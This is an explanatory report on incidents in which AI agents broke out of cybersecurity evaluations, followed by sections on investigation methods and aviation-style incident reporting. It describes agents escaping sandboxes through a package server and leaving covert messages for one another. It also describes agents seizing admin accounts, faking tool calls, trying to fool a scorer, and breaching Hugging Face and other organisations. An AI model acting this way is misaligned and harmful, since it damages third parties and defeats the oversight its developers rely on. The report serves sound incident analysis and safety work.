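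Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages and could fetch things from the internet. Agents in separate runs used this server to leave messages for each other and to get out of their sandboxes. Staff at OpenAI saw signs of both more than six weeks before the breach.

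| Date | Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board; agents on the internet without permission | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A crashed server that agents had been running as administrators | Rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes |
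| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team | An intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | Cut the agents' network access |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's public announcement of the attack | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert about odd use of Artifactory accounts | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

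### Notes on a package server

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that OpenAI had mistakenly left out of its task. The agent put a note on the Artifactory server asking other agents to upload the file. Agents browsing the server found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

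A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about the same time, but OpenAI hasn't said what the team concluded or whom it told. The team may have thought this was ordinary activity in the wrong place, since OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool and gives some runs limited internet access. A request for a missing file also doesn't look like the start of an attack on another company.

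The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI saw the unauthorised internet access and "took no decisive action". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that the company "knew" in late May. The published evidence shows only that one team knew. The remedy depends on whether that team failed to tell anyone who could act, or told someone who then made the wrong decision.

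Finding out more in May could have been quick. The agents were still leaving notes in ordinary files, in readable English, and anyone who opened a few would have seen that agents in separate runs were communicating. OpenAI later dated the first outside request through the server to the minute, so a record of it existed too.

### The alert of 27 June

A month later, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. The on-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages for one another and to reach other machines. They had already explained much of the activity when they advised letting the test continue.

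OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that would be alarming from an accounting system may look like a normal by-product of ExploitGym.

The staff seem to have missed how much access the agents had gained. The evening before, agents had given themselves two administrator accounts on Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone finding these accounts until July. Agents had also been reaching the internet for a month. The team that noticed this in May knew part of the explanation that the on-call staff needed, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the two groups shared information.

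The on-call staff could have justified a pause without that explanation. Suppose that an escape into outside systems would do 100 times as much harm as a needless pause. By the same reasoning as for automatic halts, a pause is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of preventing such an escape. The figure of 100 is invented, but pausing an evaluation usually does little more than delay it, and these agents were already using the network in ways nobody had intended.

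OpenAI may have been most reluctant to lose time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. This shows that two people had identified one of the main weaknesses before the incident and that reporting it to executives achieved nothing, but it doesn't show that the release schedule influenced the on-call staff in June.

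### What the July repair fixed

Late on 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had been controlling the server as administrators. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. They reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

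The rebuild was quick and competent as a server repair. On 6 July the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had found another way to the internet, and 16 hours after that they had a new message board, which they wrote into folder names. OpenAI researchers said in a conference talk, covered in Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the agents had been finding each other and building on each other's work for roughly two months by the time the company caught up with them.

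The responders had worked out how the agents became administrators and closed that route, but they did not understand why agents in supposedly separate tests were attacking the server together. They cleared the message board only as a "side effect" of rebuilding the server, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response did not know the board existed, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

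OpenAI's later investigation found several causes that the July repair had left in place. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI had let the agents work on these tasks for an extremely long time, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board and join in. The research model had also been trained while the original board was up, and during that training it had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

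After the repair, the same model returned to the same hopeless tasks with access to the same kind of server. It had lost only one route and some old messages, so a new board was likely, though perhaps not within two days.

The responders couldn't have found all these causes over a holiday weekend. OpenAI needed until late August to publish its explanation, with help from outside specialists. The responders could keep the tests off without a full explanation, but they had to recognise that they had explained the break-in to the server and not the agents' behaviour, and someone with the authority to approve a restart had to treat that gap as a reason to wait.

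### How Hugging Face stopped the agents

Hugging Face's staff stopped the agents despite knowing less about them than OpenAI's staff did. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the attack showed up when several of those alerts fitted together. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's reconstruction, puts the last agent action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The team still didn't know whose agents they were, which model ran them or what they were trying to do.

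This takeover succeeded but came late, 46 hours after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, on a Saturday. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, as one of the company's improvements, that a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests somebody could have responded sooner over the weekend.

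To find out what the agents had touched, Hugging Face had AI models analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but could not name its source. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff had known about agents on the internet in May, the message board in June and the compromised server in early July, but still didn't suspect that their own tests were behind the attack.

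### From an alert to an explanation in two days

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory. The responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

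The secrets were stolen more than two and a half hours after the alert. If the responders had been following OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, they would probably have stopped the agents before then. Stopping them quickly would have helped a lot that afternoon, even though nobody yet knew what the agents had done elsewhere.

The two companies found the explanation by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking the victim for help.

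OpenAI (2026) disclosed the event on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and saying its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement left out the sighting in May, the alert in June and the repair in early July. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledged that the company had at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now attributed the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks.

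The two descriptions call for different repairs. A security team that finds a hole in a server will close it. If a model looks for holes whenever it gets stuck, someone also has to change its training, give it an acceptable way to stop, and watch for the same behaviour wherever else the model runs.

### Whether stopping or isolation would have been enough

A sceptic might argue that OpenAI could have kept Hugging Face safe without understanding its agents, either by stopping the tests in June or by building sandboxes with no path to the internet.

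The sceptic has a strong case on isolation. An agent that can't send anything out can't break into another company. The sighting in May showed that the barrier had failed, and closing the gap required no theory about message boards or training rewards. On 20 July, long before it had a full explanation, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, cut the sandboxes' outside connections and then removed Artifactory from the sandboxes.

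But OpenAI had tested its sandboxes and believed they were already isolated. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory that nobody knew about. Stronger isolation would have made an escape less likely, though it would have somewhat hindered research that needs outside software, and staff would still have needed to look for signs that the isolation was failing. Even after OpenAI had tightened its network controls, another agent got limited internet access in September.

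Stopping the test on 27 June would have helped less than it seems. Agents in other runs were using the same server, and the model had already learned its habits in training. If staff had restarted the test a few days later without learning more, they would have been in the same position as on 7 July. The July outage came closest to showing the effect of such a pause. The crash and repair stopped the tests for more than two days, and agents were on the internet again within a day of the restart.

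A stop with no restart date would have worked much better and given people time to investigate, but they would still have had to know what to stop. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still in use.

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards might have been enough too. In later experiments, giving models the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's public products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These experiments were early and used a test that OpenAI designed after the incident. OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards off because they can hide the full extent of a model's abilities.

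So isolation or an open-ended stop could have protected Hugging Face without a full diagnosis. But OpenAI wanted to restart the tests within days, and it needed a diagnosis to do that safely.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on these tests. When the company checked after the incident, it found that its current monitors would have flagged the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

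About 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data. A driver gets only a few seconds to act, but here anyone who understood the danger and had the authority to stop the tests had ample time to do so.

The finding is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about attacking systems, and some remarked that their actions were probably unauthorised. But OpenAI was testing its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and it says that during its review it made them better at spotting this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". The finding also concerns the monitors OpenAI was running in August, which may have been better than the ones it could have switched on in early July. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless runs the same monitors would have flagged.

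A page also wouldn't have guaranteed a stop. The alert on 27 June reached people, who investigated it, found the message board and let the test continue. A page on 9 or 10 July would have gone to a security team that thought it had just fixed the problem. The team might have been alarmed to see agents back on the same server, or might have assumed the page was related to the incident it had closed. The monitors could at least have shown staff the agents' reasons, which a network scan can't do.

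### Hindsight and OpenAI's own account

The warnings in this account look obvious because it includes only the ones that mattered. OpenAI's staff presumably saw many other oddities in May and June that came to nothing. Judging how badly they did would require knowing how many alerts like the one on 27 June they handled each week, and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI hasn't published those numbers.

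Some of these decisions were more excusable than others. In May, it was hard to foresee that agents asking for missing files would end up attacking another company. But by 5 July the responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and when they restarted the tests two days later, they could have recognised that this was a mistake.

OpenAI is also describing its own failure while under investigation. The Alabama attorney general's office sent it a subpoena the week it published its report, according to Axios. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post admits fault by saying they "should have". Neither says the signals could have prevented the breach, as The Next Web's headline does.

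Much of the account is damaging to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe. The company disclosed the May sighting, the June decision and that its training had rewarded bad behaviour. The date of the breach also appears in Hugging Face's records. OpenAI disclosed much less about its employees' reasoning than about its agents'. Nobody outside the company can tell why the May team's observation went no further, or what the on-call staff believed when they let the test run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

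The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research doesn't fill these gaps, because it set out to study the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so the late May sighting fell outside its scope.

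## Explaining a failure: from logs to a tested cause

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, its staff could explain how agents had taken over a server but not why the agents had tried. Finding out why takes roughly seven steps: preserving the evidence, building a timeline, listing the possible causes, testing them, describing the conditions that contributed, recommending a fix and checking that it works.

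For example, after an agent deleted Summer Yue's emails, she believed that compaction, in which an agent condenses its session to save space, had dropped the instruction to confirm before acting. This guess is plausible, and an investigator with the right records could test it.

### Saving the evidence and putting it in order

Repairs can destroy evidence. Restarting an agent can erase its session, and rebuilding a server wipes whatever agents left there unless someone copies the storage first, as OpenAI's responders did in July. An investigator of Yue's case would want the whole session, including the text the model received before and after each compaction, which screenshots of the conversation can't show.

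A timeline can rule out a cause before anyone runs an experiment. If the agent deleted its first email before the first compaction, Yue's explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. But the order of events can be hard to establish. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, the agents' transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time, then checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

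Timelines also encourage hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to overestimate how easily someone could have foreseen it. Recording what the people on duty could see at each decision helps. A stricter check is to mix the alert that mattered with harmless ones, give them all to staff who don't know the outcome, and count how many of the staff would have stopped the run.

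### More than one cause

Investigators should list several possible causes before testing any, because it is easy to settle on the first plausible one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possibilities into three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model and its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

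If Yue was right, her case involved all of these. The size of the inbox triggered compaction (a contextual factor), compaction dropped an instruction (a system factor), and the agent then deleted mail without asking (a cognitive error). To prevent a repeat, OpenClaw's developers could protect standing instructions from compaction, and a user could deny the agent permission to delete anything.

Investigators who stop at the cognitive error can recommend little except using a better model. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. Someone who saw only the bad code might blame the model's reasoning.

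Accident investigators make a similar mistake when they stop at "human error". HFACS, a classification system for aviation accidents, has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation. In the Tempe crash, the operator's phone use was an unsafe act. Uber's failure to check on its operators was a supervision problem, which replacing the operator would not have fixed.

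### Testing a cause when every run is different

Engineers can replay a recorded drive through a car's software and expect much the same result each time. An AI agent may act differently on the same task, because a language model's output is partly random and the websites and other agents it interacts with change. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, and investigators have to run the task many times to compare how often the failure happens with and without the suspected cause.

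For Yue's agent, investigators could copy the inbox and run the task 20 times with compaction and 20 times without it, using a context window large enough for the whole session. If the agent deletes mail without asking in 12 of the runs with compaction and only one of the runs without it, compaction almost certainly contributes. To test whether the lost instruction is the cause, they could do another 20 runs with compaction, adding the instruction back each time. If the deletions stop, Yue was right that losing the instruction caused them.

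The rarer a failure is, the more runs it takes to test a repair. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 runs without failing, so 100 clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked. It takes 299 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

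Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that produce a failure only in combination. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. Testing every combination of three changes requires eight versions of the model, and testing every combination of ten requires 1,024.

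An agent's written reasoning can suggest likely causes but can't confirm them, because the reason a model gives may not be the one that drives its behaviour. If an agent writes that it is cheating because its task is impossible, investigators should give it a solvable task and see whether it still cheats. Ezell and colleagues also cite research suggesting that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. Using such penalties as a fix may leave the behaviour in place and make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence in the next investigation.

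Reruns show which situations set off a behaviour, but not where the tendency came from. For that, investigators need the training records, to check how often the model did something similar in training and whether it was rewarded. A stronger test, called ablation, is to train the model again without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears, though this could be very expensive for a leading model.

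Once the tests are done, investigators should name every condition that probably made the harm possible, including those that could not have caused it alone. They should then test the proposed repair on variations of the incident, as Volvo did with 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. For an agent, some variations should keep the impossible task but block the route the agent used before, a test that OpenAI's July repair would have failed.

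### What an AI company has to keep

Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. METR adds that they need access to training data and staff. The table shows the purpose of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the developer's standing instructions | What people told the agent to do | Web pages or other agents may have given it further instructions |
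| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did and saw | The agent may have altered the record |
| Written reasoning | What reasons the agent gave | It may leave out the real one |
| Scaffolding code and tool permissions | What the agent could reach, and what information it missed | Some of it may belong to other companies |
| Access to run the model | Whether the failure stops when one thing changes | The developer may have withdrawn the model |
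| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | They are secret, very large and costly to search |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew and why they acted | Memories fade, and employees may fear blame |

Outsiders rarely see most of this. Companies contribute to public AI incident databases voluntarily, and the entries usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request. They also point out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" before the EU had described how to do one.

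### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI set a period that began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read came from the week of 7 to 13 July. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

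The investigators had to find out how much evidence they were missing. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find which agent wrote the message for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

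OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, this time by searching for any agent whose transcript mentioned the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators matched 99 to an agent in the enlarged set. They concluded that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. One miss in 100 supports a slightly weaker claim, that the agents wrote at least about 95 per cent, which is still far more than the earlier 30 per cent.

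The fuller evidence showed that agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly substituted a different command. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps used to set them up were still visible, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. An investigator who relied on the transcript alone could have been misled about what an agent did, so a company also needs records that its agents can't reach.

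The investigation also corrected an early account of the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. But according to Redwood Research, within four hours the agents had developed a way to generate the "flags", the data that proves an agent has broken into its target. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. Most joined the attack to learn how to fool that scorer.

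OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. Keeping the answers more secure would therefore have done little to remove the motive. The evidence for the motive is an AI model's classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and classified it as the main motive of about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

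### What the terms kept from the investigators

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't do the most useful experiments. For example, they thought impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, but they couldn't give the same model solvable tasks to see whether it cheated less. They produced a detailed timeline and strong candidate causes, none of which had been tested.

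OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour, the models, their instructions or the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. The investigators say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

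They acknowledge a weakness in their method. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and little time, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

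The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. Using a model from another company might have reduced the risk of collusion, but people would still have needed to check a good sample by hand.

Critics object more strongly to the terms. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, as the NTSB can after a transport accident. Other critics argue that investigators who depend on an invitation can't be fully independent, because a company can decline to invite them next time. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected judgement calls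 during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The objection is stronger against the report's scope than against its findings. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and supplied the evidence that exposed the gaps in its first selection, and the published findings are unflattering. But OpenAI also chose the dates and excluded its own conduct from the investigation, so readers can learn a lot about what the agents did in July but almost nothing about why OpenAI failed to stop them.

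### METR's call for routine investigations

METR published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

As The Decoder summarises the plan, investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. Then they would look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned repairs would deal with the cause. They would need to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests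 narrower investigations to give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was closer to one of these narrower investigations.

METR argues that such incidents are common enough to justify a standing process. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information.

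The count of 44 shows that the problem extends beyond one company and one test. Nobody can use it to calculate how often agents misbehave, because the number of runs in which someone would have noticed misbehavior is unknown. A company that searches its logs thoroughly may also report more incidents than one that barely looks.

### Two failures that people recognised late

Investigators may at first mistake one kind of incident for another. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes a firewall alert during the agent's training. The team first treated it as a "conventional security incident", but the agent had caused it. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake when they repaired their server in July.

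Firewall alerts can show that suspicious traffic left a server, but not whether an intruder or an agent sent it. To find out, investigators have to match the times of the alerts with the agent's record of tool calls. In one mode of ROME's training system, every request from the agent to the model passed through a single proxy, with the session's history attached, so the proxy was a convenient place to collect such a record. A security team that suspects a break-in should save records like these immediately, even if nobody yet suspects the agent.

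Anthropic had the records it needed but did not find the incidents in them for months. It began searching on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

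A partner company, Irregular, ran the test environment. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the companies, it did. Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. In one run it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it added two alignment problems to its diagnosis: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the 31 August statement.

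The July account already contained some of the evidence for the revised diagnosis. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, had reasoned that publishing it would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

A separate incident also counts against a purely operational explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model took unauthorised actions on the internet in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, after the testers had deliberately given it access. This suggests that a false belief about internet access wasn't the whole cause, but doesn't prove it, because the two tests differed in other ways.

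The three models in Anthropic's incidents also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better but warns against relying on it, because the incidents were not a controlled experiment. Each model faced a different scenario, which could also explain the difference in behaviour.

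Someone could separate the two by running all three models many times through all three scenarios in a sealed copy of the environment. They could also change the prompt to say which systems were off limits, since Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Rerunning only the scenarios that failed would take much less work than rerunning the whole collection, which had six failures in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, it would take about 70,000 runs without a failure to show that a repair had worked. In July, Anthropic was discussing an outside review in which METR would see every transcript and could sample from the models involved, which would make such experiments possible.

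## Reporting failures: aviation's confidential system and the AI schemes modelled on it

A company that finds the cause of a failure can fix its own systems, but other companies may repeat the failure unless somebody tells them. Since 1976, people who work in US aviation have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system and passes on the lessons. The designers of a new reporting scheme for AI agents cite ASRS as their model.

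### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and gone down to 1,800 feet too early.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew flying the same approach had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. TWA's pilots never heard about the hazard. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

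The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported their mistakes were reporting them to the agency that could punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency expected to receive more information if NASA handled the reports and kept the reporters anonymous. NASA knew a lot about aviation and could not punish pilots. It opened the new system on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

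### From a pilot's form to a public database

A reporter fills in a form with details such as the weather, the airspace and the equipment, then describes what happened in their own words. Most reports now go first to an airline's own reporting scheme. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025, projected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 85 per cent of them.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. If a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, they write an alert.

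The analysts then choose some reports for closer study. They combine reports of the same event, and may phone a reporter to clear up a detail. They delete the names of people and airlines, and anything else that could identify the reporter. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It destroys the original report once the finished version is in a public database. It also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

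NASA sends alerts to whoever could fix the hazard, such as an airport manager, a manufacturer or an FAA office, but it cannot order them to act.

NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts in June 2026, according to its *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Over 50 years it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports.

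The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter on why organisations set up such systems, quotes an older estimate of $3 million for 30,000 reports, or $100 each. Electronic forms have made the work cheaper, but NASA's analysts now handle four times as many reports for the same money, before adjusting for inflation. They probably read a smaller share of them closely. The triage teams at AI labs face the same pressure.

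### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA promises not to use an ASRS report, or anything it learns from one, as evidence in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA also withholds the reporter's name from the FAA.

The FAA may still learn of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. In that case it can record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

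- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Pilots can use the returned strip to prove that they filed a report. They can file any number of reports, but they can normally escape a penalty only once in five years, because a recorded violation counts against them for that long.

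In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a pilot's licence, describes using aviation's confidential reporting system. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina took it as permission and flew through a corner of busy controlled airspace. The mistake did no harm, and a pilot with something to lose might easily have kept quiet about it. But the same garbled message could mislead another pilot who had less room for error.

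### A painted X in Los Angeles

In one case that NASA uses to encourage reporting, a pilot reported a patch of concrete beside Runway 25L at Los Angeles International Airport that looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A pilot who turned onto it could run off the runway. According to Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting*, in January 2023 NASA sent the airport manager a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of its two types of written alert.

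The airport replied that the concrete was part of a road tunnel and couldn't be removed. Workers had already painted it green with a yellow X, and the markings met the standards. But the airport accepted that pilots might not see them in bad weather. It said it would repaint the X, make it larger and move it closer to the edge of the runway.

The airport had the authority and money to repaint the X, but it didn't know how the concrete looked to a pilot in bad weather. Its markings met the standards, so it had no reason to look again until one report described the pilot's view. NASA's published account ends with the airport's written promise to repaint the X and doesn't confirm that the airport did so.

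Other alerts in the briefing had similarly modest results. One concerned two aviation charts that showed a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, going in different directions. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date by which it expected to correct the charts. These are plausible improvements, but nobody can say whether any of them prevented a crash.

### What fifty years of reports can show

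NASA says ASRS contributed to several larger changes. One is crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. Another is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from chatting or doing unrelated work during critical parts of a flight. NASA also traces the beginnings of the collision-avoidance system now in airliners to ASRS. It describes contributions in phrases such as "considerable ASRS input", but does not say whether these changes would have happened anyway.

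Flying has become much safer since 1976, but researchers can't easily tell how much of that is due to ASRS. Over the same years, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained crews in better simulators and fitted alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Nobody ran a similar aviation system without confidential reporting for comparison. NASA itself calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

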